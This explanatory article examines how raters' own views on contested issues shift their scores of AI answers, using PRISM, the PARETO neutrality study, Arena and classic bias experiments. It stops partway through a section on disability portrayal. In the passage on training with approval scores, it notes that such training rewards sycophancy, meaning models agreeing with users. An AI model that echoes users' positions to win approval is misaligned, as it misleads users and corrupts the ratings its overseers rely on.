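# How raters' own views and their quality scores come apart when they judge AI answers on contested topics

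## What a rating of an AI answer contains

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that learns to write from large amounts of text. The companies that develop these models pay or recruit people to judge the models' answers. A person who scores, ranks or labels answers is called a rater, though research papers also use "annotator" or "labeler". Developers use the ratings to train their models, and both developers and outsiders use them to compare models.

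A low score for a recipe or a piece of code usually means that the answer was bad. Low scores are harder to interpret on contested topics, such as abortion, immigration, religion or sexual content, where large groups hold opposed positions based on their values. A rater who gives a low score to an answer about abortion may object to the writing, object to the opinion in it, or think that a machine should not have addressed the question at all, and the score doesn't show which.

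### Who rates, and in what form

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors were hired to rate answers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. They were recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, with a screening test that favoured people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful output. The contractors mostly judged answers to other people's requests, so they had to guess what the requester had wanted. Paid rating is still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

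Other raters are volunteers. Arena, a public website that grew out of a research project at UC Berkeley, lets visitors enter a prompt and compare answers from two models, whose names are hidden until after the vote. Visitors pick the better answer, declare a tie or reject both. Under its former name, LMArena, the site described not paying voters as a strength because their votes then come from genuine interest. Anyone can vote, and Arena's *FAQ* lists enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users among the voters. Because these voters choose to take part, they are not a random sample of the public.

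Raters may score an answer, choose between two answers, or rank several. OpenAI's contractors scored overall quality from 1 to 7. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, with statements such as "I approve of this AI response". Arena's raters choose between two answers. OpenAI's contractors also ranked four to nine answers at a time. Since K answers contain K(K−1)/2 pairs, each ranking supplied between 6 and 36 comparisons. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that a score for one answer, taken alone, does not change the estimates for other answers, while comparisons link the estimates to one another.

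A rubric is a written list of criteria. A rater or a language model checks the answer against each criterion, and a formula combines the results. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a simple version in which the total is a weighted sum of the criterion scores. The rubric's designer chooses the criteria and often the weights, while a rater who gives a single score without a rubric chooses both, usually without writing them down. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares training a model with human-written rubrics to training it with a language model that awards a single score without criteria.

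Training by human feedback uses such verdicts to change a model's behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues did this in three steps. First, contractors wrote sample answers, which the model learned to imitate. Next, the contractors ranked answers that the model had produced, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings. Finally, the language model was trained to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the result reflected the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves.

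Arena converts its votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every AI model a strength R and sets the probability that model A beats model B at σ(R_A − R_B), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears in the ranking. Developers can also enter unreleased models under code names and receive the results privately, so strangers' votes help decide which version of a model the public gets.

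### Four judgements behind one number

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the law should let same-sex couples adopt children, and the chatbot replies that it should. The answer is clear and keeps to the question, but it cites no studies and ends with an appeal to keep an open heart. Four hypothetical raters score the answer on a scale from 1 to 5.

Marta supports adoption by same-sex couples but gives the answer a 2, because she has read far better defences of her view and the moralizing at the end irritates her. Owen opposes such adoptions and thinks the conclusion is wrong, but he gives a 4 because the answer is easy to follow and deals with what the user asked. Ruth also opposes them and gives a 2, but she would have given the same score to an answer that agreed with her, because she thinks a chatbot shouldn't pass judgment on how people form families. Deniz supports adoption and gives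 a 4, mostly out of pleasure at the conclusion, and would have given the same prose a 1 if it had reached the opposite one.

A rater's *issue position* is the side they take on the issue itself. It exists before anyone writes an answer, and a survey question can measure it. Stray and colleagues, for example, asked whether abortion should be legal. *Topic acceptance* is the view that an AI model may properly discuss, depict or answer questions about the subject. Ruth does not hold this view, and people on either side of the adoption question could share her objection. *Stance agreement* is how closely the position expressed in the answer matches the rater's issue position. It depends on both the rater and the answer, so Owen disagrees with this answer but would agree with an otherwise identical one that took the opposite side. The *quality rating* is the number a rater gives when asked how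 good an answer is. It should express only the rater's judgement of how well the answer treats its subject, including its evidence, accuracy, clarity and tone, but in practice it can also reflect the rater's issue position, topic acceptance and stance agreement.

The four scores average 3, though no rater gave a 3. The two supporters average 3, and so do the two opponents. An analyst who saw only these averages would conclude that the raters' opinions did not affect their scores, which is far from true of Deniz.

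A rating form can include extra questions about an answer and still not record the rater's own view. OpenAI's contractors gave each answer a score from 1 to 7 and filled in eleven yes-or-no checks, including whether it contained sexual content, expressed an opinion or expressed a moral judgement. The last two checks recorded whether the answer took a stance, but none of the eleven recorded whether the contractor agreed with it.

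### A simple model of the rating

A short equation keeps the components apart. The rating that rater *i* gives to answer *j* is

$$r_{ij} = a_i + \sum_k w_{ik}\,x_{jk} + b_i\,s_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

- $a_i$ is the rater's general leniency, the level from which this person starts whatever the answer.
- $x_{jk}$ is the amount of feature *k* in the answer: its length, say, or the evidence it names. Whether the answer takes up the topic or declines to is also a feature, and topic acceptance enters the model through it.
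- $w_{ik}$ is the weight that this rater puts on that feature. It can be negative.
- $s_{ij}$ is stance agreement, from −1 for full disagreement to +1 for full agreement, with 0 for an answer that takes no side.
- $b_i$ is the pull of agreement, the number of points that it is worth to this rater.
- $e_{ij}$ is error: tiredness, a careless click, and whatever else would come out differently on another day.

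A rater's position on the issue affects the rating through $s_{ij}$ and has no separate term. Raters on one side of an issue may also, as a group, weigh certain features differently from raters on the other.

The values below fit the equation for the invented raters, with the error set to zero. Each of the three columns after leniency shows a weight multiplied by a feature, and the agreement column shows $b_i s_{ij}$.

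| Rater | Issue position | Leniency | Thin, preachy argument | Clear and to the point | Takes up the topic | Agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | supports | 3 | −2 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Owen | opposes | 3 | 0 | +1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 4 |
| Ruth | opposes | 3 | 0 | +1 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Deniz | supports | 2 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +1.5 | 4 |
| Average | | 2.75 | −0.5 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.25 | 3 |

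Anyone who receives only the average score sees just the 3 in the bottom corner of the table. Averaging over many raters is useful because it shrinks the error term. However, it does not recover any rater's leniency, weights, pull or stance agreement, or even the group average of each, because many other tables would produce the same 3.

The effect of agreement on the average rating depends heavily on the make-up of the panel. If every rater adds one point for agreement and subtracts one for disagreement, a panel with equal numbers on each side produces an average that shows no effect of opinion, even though opinion changed every score. With 80 supporters and 20 opponents, an answer in favour of adoption gains 0.6 points on average and an equally well-made answer against it loses 0.6, a gap of 1.2 points that looks like a difference in quality. When raters give opposite weights to the same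 feature, those effects can cancel too. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) notes that raters may prefer different answers to an open-ended question while the average ratings come out similar, and infers that several answers can be equally good. That may be so, but two groups with opposite tastes would produce the same averages.

Asking a rater to choose between two answers removes the effect of how harsh or lenient that rater is. When the same rater compares answers *j* and *m*, the preference depends on the difference $r_{ij} - r_{im}$, in which $a_i$ cancels out. The agreement term becomes $b_i(s_{ij} - s_{im})$, which is zero only if both answers are equally close to the rater's position or if agreement doesn't affect that rater's judgment. In principle, a rubric with fixed weights removes the differences in $w_{ik}$, but the rater still has to decide whether an answer meets a criterion such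 as "treats both sides fairly", and the rater's opinion can influence that decision.

Researchers already use models of this build. The nearest relative comes from Twitter, where volunteers write explanatory notes on misleading posts and other volunteers rate the notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, start from the premise that a rating depends on the rater's prior beliefs as well as on the note, and predict it as

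$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall tendency to rate notes helpful, $i_u$ the leniency of user *u*, $i_n$ the helpfulness of note *n*, and $f_u \cdot f_n$ the match between the viewpoints of user and note. The platform ranks notes by $i_n$ alone, the part that remains after accounting for leniency and viewpoint. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the system, now called Community Notes, still has this equation at its core and counts a note as helpful once $i_n$ reaches 0.40. The algorithm estimates viewpoints from who rated what, without asking the volunteers for their politics. This requires many notes per rater and many raters per note. The equation also gives each note a single helpfulness for everyone, whereas the weights $w_{ik}$ can represent Marta and Owen wanting different things from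 an answer.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) apply a Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing tests, to ratings of hate speech. The model separates how hateful a comment is from the difficulty of the survey question and the severity of the rater. They warn that a single score merges these components. The model's basic equation has no term for whether the rater agrees with the comment, so it would correct for Deniz's low starting point but not for enthusiasm about the conclusion.

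Raters differ in how much weight they give to particular features of an answer, but each person's weights are hard to measure. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 scored answers from 1,396 people and found stable differences in how much each person's ratings depended on concrete features, especially length. With a median of six conversations per person, the estimates for any one individual were poor.

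### PRISM: ratings with a survey attached

Chen and colleagues took their data from PRISM, a public dataset that links ratings to detailed profiles of the raters. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues surveyed 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants were born in 75 countries and included samples matched to the census for the United Kingdom and the United States. Of these, 1,396 then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see.

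Participants wrote their own prompts under one of three headings. In the controversy-guided conversations, about 30 percent of the total, they were asked to raise something on which people in their community, culture or country would disagree. Abortion, gender and LGBTQ+ identity, and the Israel–Palestine conflict came up significantly more often in these conversations. Participants received no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so each decided how much weight to give different qualities. Kirk and colleagues asked for scores rather than a simple choice between answers, partly because scores can be converted into rankings but not the reverse. They acknowledge that one person's 70 is hard to compare with another's, which is the problem of $a_i$.

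The survey also gives a rough idea of how much the influence of agreement might vary between raters. Asked how important various qualities are in an AI model, most participants put factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness near the top, with averages between 86 and 89 out of 100. Alignment with values averaged 54, with replies spread widely on both sides. Participants stated these principles before rating any answers, and may not reward the same qualities when they rate.

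PRISM dates from 2024, and its ratings from November and December 2023. It used models that are now old, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and the researchers instructed them to answer in 50 words or fewer, which leaves little room to present two sides of an argument. The scores are therefore better evidence about raters than about current models. A follow-up study re-recruited 530 of the raters two years later.

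Stray and colleagues point out that the dataset does not record participants' positions on contested issues. A researcher can see how a participant scored an answer about abortion, along with that person's age, religion and country, but not whether the person thinks abortion should be legal. The researcher therefore has to guess from demographics whether the participant agreed with the answer's stance. Because participants wrote their own prompts, a second rater from the other side of the issue rarely scored the same answer.

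## How far a rater's position on the issue moves the score

In the equation above, $b_i$ is the number of points rater *i* adds when an answer agrees with their own position. The values for Deniz (1.5 points) and Owen (0.5 points) were invented. Psychologists had been measuring real values for decades before people began rating chatbots, using experiments on research reports, logical arguments and television news.

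### Research reports, syllogisms and television news

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, gave 48 undergraduates two made-up studies on whether the death penalty deters murder. Half of the students supported capital punishment and half opposed it. One study found a deterrent effect and the other found none. According to Guess and Coppock (2020), who later repeated the experiment, one study used figures over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the experimenters varied which method went with which finding. After reading the details and some published criticism, the students scored how well each study had been done, from −8 to 8.

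Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that found deterrence an average score of 1.5 and the other study −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. Because opponents scored both studies below zero, the effect of their view shows only in the gap between the two scores, which was 1.8 points, compared with 3.1 for supporters. Scores for how convincing the studies were followed the same pattern. Psychologists call this *biased assimilation*, in which people readily accept evidence for their own view and look hard for faults in evidence against it. Guess and Coppock got almost the same result from 118 people online in 2014, with gaps of 3.2 points among supporters and 2.8 among opponents.

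Lord and colleagues also concluded that reading mixed evidence pushed the two camps further apart, but this finding has held up less well. Every student in the original experiment read both reports, so there was no comparison group. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, both supporters and opponents shifted their views in the direction of the evidence they had read. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that real polarization does happen but is infrequent. People can therefore give a study a low rating and still learn from it. Likewise, a low score from someone who disagrees with an AI answer doesn't show that the person learned nothing from it.

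Logic leaves much less room for honest disagreement than research methods do. In experiments on *belief bias*, people read a syllogism, which is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and say whether the conclusion must follow. According to the reference page *belief bias*, the usual instructions tell participants to assume that the premises are true. One example is roughly this: nothing addictive is cheap, some cigarettes are cheap, so some cigarettes are not addictive. The conclusion follows, although most people believe it is false.

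Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) ran three experiments of this kind in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015) reports that 92 percent of participants accepted a believable conclusion whether or not it followed from the premises. When the conclusion was unbelievable, 46 percent accepted it if it followed and 8 percent if it did not. Believability therefore raised acceptance by 46 percentage points for valid arguments and 84 points for invalid ones.

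There are competing explanations for that last pattern. In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe a *selective scrutiny* account, in which people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if the conclusion seems wrong. On the rival account, people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. If selective scrutiny also operates when people rate AI answers, a rater who agrees with an answer will miss weak reasoning that an opponent would catch. The opponent would give a lower score and might also identify the answer's faults more accurately.

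Neither experiment tested an answer that gives both sides. The closest precedent is a study of television news, *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985), in which 144 Stanford students watched 36 minutes of American network coverage of the 1982 massacre in the Sabra and Chatila refugee camps in Beirut. Of the students, 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. They rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 as fair. Pro-Israeli students gave it 2.9 on average, pro-Arab students 6.7 and neutral students 3.8. Both the pro-Israeli and the pro-Arab students thought the same broadcasts were biased against their side, a result now known as the *hostile media effect*.

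Vallone and colleagues identified two reasons why pro-Arab and pro-Israeli students disagreed about the fairness of the same broadcasts. The students applied different standards, since a viewer who believes that one side is plainly in the right will find an even-handed report unfair. They also perceived the content differently. Pro-Arab students recalled 42 percent of the references to Israel as favourable and 26 percent as unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students recalled 16 percent as favourable and 57 percent as unfavourable. The two groups still disagreed about fairness after the researchers statistically controlled for these perceptions.

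The effect doesn't always appear. Before the Beirut study, the same researchers asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate particular news articles about the 1980 election. The supporters didn't generally perceive the articles as hostile, but few of them cared much about either candidate. In the Beirut study, the students who considered themselves most knowledgeable perceived the most bias against their side.

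The equation defines stance agreement as 0 when an answer takes no side. Committed raters on either side of the issue may still see such an answer as leaning against their own view and score it accordingly.

### The design of PARETO

Stray and colleagues' PARETO dataset is the most direct measurement of how much raters' agreement with an AI answer's stance affects their ratings. It covers 20 disputed American policy issues, including abortion, gun control, deportation, the minimum wage and school vouchers. For each issue, the researchers chose one survey question to divide people into two sides. They then took ten questions per issue from Reddit posts, some neutral and others heavily loaded towards one side, and lightly edited them into prompts.

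Each of the 200 prompts received eight answers, for a total of 1,600. Five were the default answers of Llama Maverick, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer arguing for each side, in a declarative tone and without disclaimers. It then condensed these two into a balanced answer with a short opening, a paragraph of equal length for each side, and a closing on the trade-offs. The order of the sides varied. The researchers asked for about 150 words per answer and removed bold type and headings so that layout would not affect the scores.

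Participants gave their own position on four randomly chosen issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated their agreement with seven statements: that the answer was fair, that it included their view, that it was biased against their view, that it summarized the issue well, that they approved of it, that they trusted the AI, and that they would use the AI in future. The 7,434 participants gave 208,152 ratings in total. They came from the survey platform Prolific, with recruitment targets of 45 percent conservatives, 40 percent liberals and 15 percent moderates. They were mostly women and somewhat young, so they do not exactly represent the country.

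Stray and colleagues use the ratings to define political neutrality. Let $A_1(x,y)$ and $A_2(x,y)$ be the approval that the two sides give to answer *y* to prompt *x*. An answer is on the Pareto frontier, $P(x)$, if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier where the two sides' approval is closest:

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in P(x)} |A_1(x,y) - A_2(x,y)|$$

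They call this point *maximum equal approval*. An answer at this point must be on the frontier and have equal approval from both sides. Refusing to answer might treat the sides equally, but it is not on the frontier if both would prefer a real answer. An answer that one side loves and the other hates may well be on the frontier, but its approval is unequal. The researchers could only compare the eight kinds of answer they had tested, so a better one may exist.

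The definition comes from work on conflict mediation, in which a neutral party is useful because both sides trust it. Stray and colleagues discuss several objections, including that treating unequal sides equally can preserve an existing imbalance of power, and that somebody has to decide which positions count as a side. They reply that equal weight often helps the smaller group, and that people frequently dispute which side holds the power. The definition also doesn't refer directly to truth. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments and so push the balance point towards accuracy, but they leave that for others to test.

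### What changing sides does to approval

The researchers converted agreement with "I approve of this AI response" to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), so one step on the five-point scale is worth 0.25. The averages below cover all 20 issues. "Conservative" and "liberal" describe a person's position on the issue, not how they vote. Most participants held a mix of conservative and liberal positions.

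| Answer | Approval from conservative side | Approval from liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The first two rows make it possible to separate stance from everything else, at least for groups. Suppose that a group's approval of a one-sided answer is $q + bs$, where *q* is what the group thinks of such answers apart from the stance, and *b* and *s* are the pull and the stance agreement of the earlier equation, with *s* at either +1 or −1. For the conservative side,

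$$q = \frac{0.74 + 0.47}{2} = 0.605, \qquad b = \frac{0.74 - 0.47}{2} = 0.135$$

and for the liberal side *q* is 0.615 and *b* is again 0.135. Switching an answer from the opposing side to one's own therefore adds 2*b*, or 0.27, for either group. That is slightly more than one full step on the five-point scale.

Averaged across the two groups, the conservative and liberal answers both scored 0.61. If one set had been better written, both groups should have favoured it to some extent, which would have raised its average. Any difference in general quality was too small to show up in these averages.

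The side an answer takes affects its score more than twice as much as which company's model wrote it. Evaluators usually care about the differences between models, but the best and worst of the five default answers differ by 0.05 among raters on the conservative side and 0.11 among those on the liberal side. These gaps also partly reflect stance, since raters on the liberal side liked every default answer except Grok's noticeably more than raters on the conservative side did.

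If approval depended only on *q* and *b*, a balanced answer (*s* = 0) would score 0.605 among people on one side and 0.615 among people on the other. The actual scores are 0.68 and 0.69, both 0.075 higher. An answer that takes a person's own side scores only 0.06 higher than a balanced one, while an answer that takes the opposing side scores 0.21 lower, a difference three and a half times as large.

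The extra 0.075 has at least two possible explanations. Raters may value balance for itself, or contradicting their view may lower a score more than supporting it raises one. *Necessity, possibility and belief* gives some support to the second explanation. In its laboratory experiments, people showed a marked tendency to reject unbelievable conclusions compared with neutral ones. The paper separately reports significant evidence that people favoured believable conclusions. PARETO cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The balanced answers also had an opening and a closing that the one-sided answers lacked, which may account for some of the difference.

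By the same figures, a one-sided answer gets a higher average score than the balanced one only when a large majority of the panel agrees with it. If *p* is the share of raters who agree, this happens when 0.06*p* is greater than 0.21(1 − *p*), or when *p* exceeds about 78 percent. An evaluator would then conclude that the one-sided answer was better. Below that share, the balanced answer scores higher on average, even though each camp prefers an answer on its own side.

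Averaged over all 20 issues, approval fell by about 8 percent among both liberals and conservatives when they received a balanced answer instead of one on their side, but the drop was larger on some issues. It was 26 percent for conservatives on abortion and 14 percent for liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute the large drops to disapproval of including the opposing case at all, because both sides always got a paragraph. That is plausible, but paragraphs of equal length can differ in how well they argue, and someone who opposes abortion may also have thought that the paragraph on their side was weak.

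Even so, every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. Agreement was easiest on hate speech and school vouchers and hardest on issues such as abortion and healthcare. The best answers on hate speech and school vouchers reached 0.70 with both sides. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60 percent of issues, and the next best type did so on 15 percent. Approval was lower when the prompt was politically charged.

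### "Fair", "approve" and the reasons people gave

The wording of the statement made some difference. Moving from an answer on a person's own side to a balanced one reduced agreement with "This AI response is fair" by 2 percent or less on average, compared with about 8 percent for "I approve". Raters' opinions still seem to have influenced their judgments of fairness, because people thought one-sided answers in their favour were at least as fair as balanced ones, even though the one-sided answers left out the opposing case entirely.

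All seven statements correlated with one another, mostly strongly. The weakest correlations involved "biased against my view", the only statement for which agreement meant a worse opinion of the answer. Stray and colleagues infer that the statements measure a single underlying attitude, which they describe as ideologically motivated approval. They cite earlier research on news, in which people's ratings of accuracy, fairness and completeness also moved together. The correlations don't establish what that attitude consists of, because ratings would also move together if some answers were better than others or some raters were more generous. Participants also rated all the statements about an answer on one screen, which encourages similar replies. The 0.27 swing, rather than the correlations, links the attitude to stance.

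Participants also explained in their own words what they liked or disliked. The researchers used a language model to propose common reasons from samples of these comments, edited the lists by hand, and had another model mark which reasons appeared in each comment. They analysed comments on answers that a participant had rated very highly (the high group) or very poorly (the low group) across all seven statements. The high group made up 37 percent of cases and the low group 8 percent. One-sided answers were in the low group 14 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for balanced answers.

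Few people who liked an answer said they liked it for agreeing with them. Among favourable comments on one-sided answers, 87 percent praised clarity and concision, 78 percent praised a respectful tone, and 36 percent mentioned agreement with the user's stance. Among favourable comments on balanced answers, 10 percent mentioned agreement and 66 percent praised the answer for presenting both sides, compared with 14 percent for one-sided answers. About 40 percent of favourable comments on balanced answers praised impartiality even where the answer did not support the person's view.

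The side an answer took shifted approval by more than a full step, yet most satisfied readers said they liked the writing. People may honestly experience an answer they agree with as clear, so their comments are a poor guide to how much stance affected the score. The percentages also cover only answers that people liked, so they would leave out a reader who found an answer muddled.

Complaints about one-sided answers were mostly predictable, with 60 percent about the missing side and 39 percent about oversimplification. Of the people who strongly disliked a balanced answer, 45 percent called it one-sided or unbalanced, even though it gave each side a paragraph of the same length. This resembles the hostile media effect, though the group was small, probably around 150 comments. Another 20 percent found the answer unclear or incoherent, and 10 percent objected to false balance. One participant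 wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

### When both parties perceive the same slant

Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all of the 24 AI models tested favoured Democratic views. Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected 180,126 assessments from 10,007 Americans, who compared anonymous answers from the models on 30 political topics and judged their slant. If raters had only projected their own politics onto the answers, Democrats would have said the models leaned right and Republicans that they leaned left.

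In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), participants perceived nearly all models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies studied, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven. In one example, a model from Alibaba argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and participants judged the answer to lean left.

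The agreement between parties is evidence that ratings of slant reflect something in the answers. Republicans still perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, as the hostile media effect would predict. Because the answers were anonymous, the models' reputations can't easily explain these ratings.

Hall's Free Systems essay *AI's Political Architecture* reports quality ratings from a later run, with answers grouped by perceived slant. Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers higher than Democrats did, and the reverse held for Democratic-slanted answers. However, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers that people perceived as unslanted. Hall concludes that Americans prefer neutral answers to ones that echo their views. On this point the data seem to contradict PARETO, in which both sides preferred the answer that took their side.

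The difference may come from how the two studies defined a slanted answer. In PARETO, Stray and colleagues told the model which side to argue, so participants had no say in how the answer was classified. In the other study, participants judged the slant themselves, and they may be less inclined to call an answer slanted if they like it. The unslanted group would then contain more of the answers they liked. The studies also asked different questions, and participants may not take "quality" and "I approve" to mean the same thing. PARETO's assigned sides are the safer basis for measuring how much agreement affects the score.

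When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told models to take a neutral stance, participants considered the answers less biased and, according to Harrison, of higher quality. PARETO reports a similar result, with balanced answers scoring higher than the average of the two one-sided answers.

### Reading a position and judging it

An experiment on people who label political texts for researchers suggests that when an answer states its position plainly, misreading is a minor reason that raters who oppose it score it low. Misreading is still possible, since pro-Arab and pro-Israeli students reported very different contents for the same broadcasts.

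In 2022 and 2023, van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues showed about 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States short statements by political parties (*Whose truth is it anyway?*, 2025). Some statements took a clear position, for example that immigration should be made more difficult. Others mentioned the issue without taking a position, for example that many immigrants were crossing the border. Half of the participants saw the party's name and half saw an X in its place. All of them were asked whether, according to the sentence, the party was in favour, against, or neither.

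Nearly everyone read the clear statements correctly, and the ideological distance between reader and party had no meaningful effect on whether they did. The same was true for several other measures of ideology. Most people read a position into the vague statements, and ideology had only small effects on whether they did. Under the looser of two definitions of a stance, greater distance made Dutch participants more likely to do so and American participants less likely.

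Hiding the party's name did not reduce the effect of ideology, but it did make people less likely to read a position into a vague sentence (80 percent, down from 85).

PARETO's one-sided answers stated their positions as plainly as the clear sentences in the Dutch and American experiment. Conservatives and liberals presumably understood those arguments equally well, and the 0.27 swing came from what they thought of them. When an answer is hedged or vague, though, two raters may disagree about what it says and so score different things. The comparison is limited because participants in the experiment read single sentences, and nobody asked them to judge the sentences' quality.

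### Is the pull a bias?

A rater who thinks a claim is false has a reason to give it a lower score, so an effect of the rater's position isn't necessarily a bias. For example, part of a rater's job is to mark down an answer that asserts the death penalty cuts the murder rate if the rater has good grounds to think it does not.

The point holds even when the rater is only asked about the quality of the work. Suppose a reader is 90 percent sure that the death penalty does not deter murder. The reader also thinks that half of all studies are sound, that a sound study gets the right result 80 percent of the time, and that an unsound one is a coin toss. A sound study would then report deterrence with probability

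$$0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.26$$

while an unsound one would do so with probability 0.5. Having read a study that reports deterrence, the reader should put the chance that it is sound at 0.26/(0.26 + 0.5), or about 34 percent. For a study that reports no deterrence, the same calculation gives about 60 percent. A second reader who is 90 percent sure of the opposite should reach the opposite verdicts. Both have reasoned correctly from what they believed, and their scores would still look like biased assimilation.

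A difference in scores therefore shows bias only if the answers are identical except for the side they take, so that nothing else can explain the difference, and raters are asked to judge something that doesn't depend on the side. The syllogisms meet both conditions. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises does not depend on whether it is true, the whole argument is on the page, and the instructions tell people to accept the premises. When believability shifts acceptance of invalid arguments by 84 points, many people are making a mistake.

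The death penalty experiment meets the first condition, because each research method appeared with both results. It only partly meets the second. The students had a description of the method, so they should have learned little more from the result about how well the study was done. But an unwelcome result can still be a reasonable ground for suspecting a flaw the description omits. How much of the 3.1-point difference among supporters this justifies depends on how strong their reasons for their original belief were, which the experiment did not measure.

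In the Beirut study, pro-Arab and pro-Israeli students gave incompatible accounts of how many references to Israel were favourable, so at least one group was wrong about the content. Vallone and colleagues had no independent measure of fairness and did not say which group was wrong. Neutral students' answers were closer to the pro-Israeli group's on every item, but the researchers warn against treating them as a standard, because people who call themselves neutral may have leanings of their own.

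PARETO meets neither condition completely. The conservative and liberal answers on an issue used different arguments, and the model had been told to state them as facts, so a reader could object to a particular claim as well as to the conclusion. More importantly, "I approve of this AI response" invites people to include their opinion, so a participant who opposes gun control and disapproves of an answer in favour of it has answered the question correctly. The experiment shows that stance moves approval by 0.27, but the error that stance adds to a quality rating might be larger or smaller.

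Whether the influence of raters' views on their scores is an error also depends on what the scores are for. A company that wants to know whether people will use its product again has reason to include that influence, since approval in PARETO was correlated with trust and with willingness to use the AI again. But if the company then trains a model on those scores as though they measured quality, it rewards the model for agreeing with people, a habit known as sycophancy.

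The case for calling the influence of raters' views a bias is strongest when the dispute is about values and raters are asked how well the answer is written. Opposing adoption by same-sex couples is not a reason to rate a paragraph about it as badly organized. Deniz, who would have lowered the score from 4 to 1 if the same prose had reached the opposite conclusion, is biased in this sense. Stray and colleagues chose issues that depend on values for a related reason, which is that no fact settles a question like whether the government should cancel student debt.

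But many real questions mix values with facts, and for those the scores alone aren't enough to judge an answer. According to Harrison, Hall warns that an accurate answer can still strike people as slanted. If half of a panel believed a false claim about vaccines and half did not, their ratings could cross over just as the two sides' ratings do in PARETO. An evaluator would have to check the claim to know which half was marking down an error and which was marking down the truth.

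## Why a rater can support a topic and still mark the answer down

Raters give higher scores to answers they agree with, but those scores aren't always high. In the PARETO experiment, people's average approval of answers on their own side was equivalent to "agree" rather than "strongly agree". Some raters support a topic only in the sense that they think a chatbot should be able to discuss abortion or write about gay characters, which is less than holding a position. Either kind of supporter may give a low score because the answer treats the subject badly or because the model didn't answer. They may also know too much about the subject to be satisfied, object to an AI model taking a side or staying neutral, or have other readers in mind.

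### Poor treatment of a welcome subject

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote a short story about a blind woman doing an everyday task. The smell of fresh coffee fills the room, and "Emily felt a sense of accomplishment". A reader who is glad to see blind characters in fiction may still dislike that line. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) report in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* that 33 percent of their disabled participants called it ableist, meaning it treats disabled people as lesser. Those participants objected to excessive praise, a childlike portrayal and low expectations of a blind person's life.

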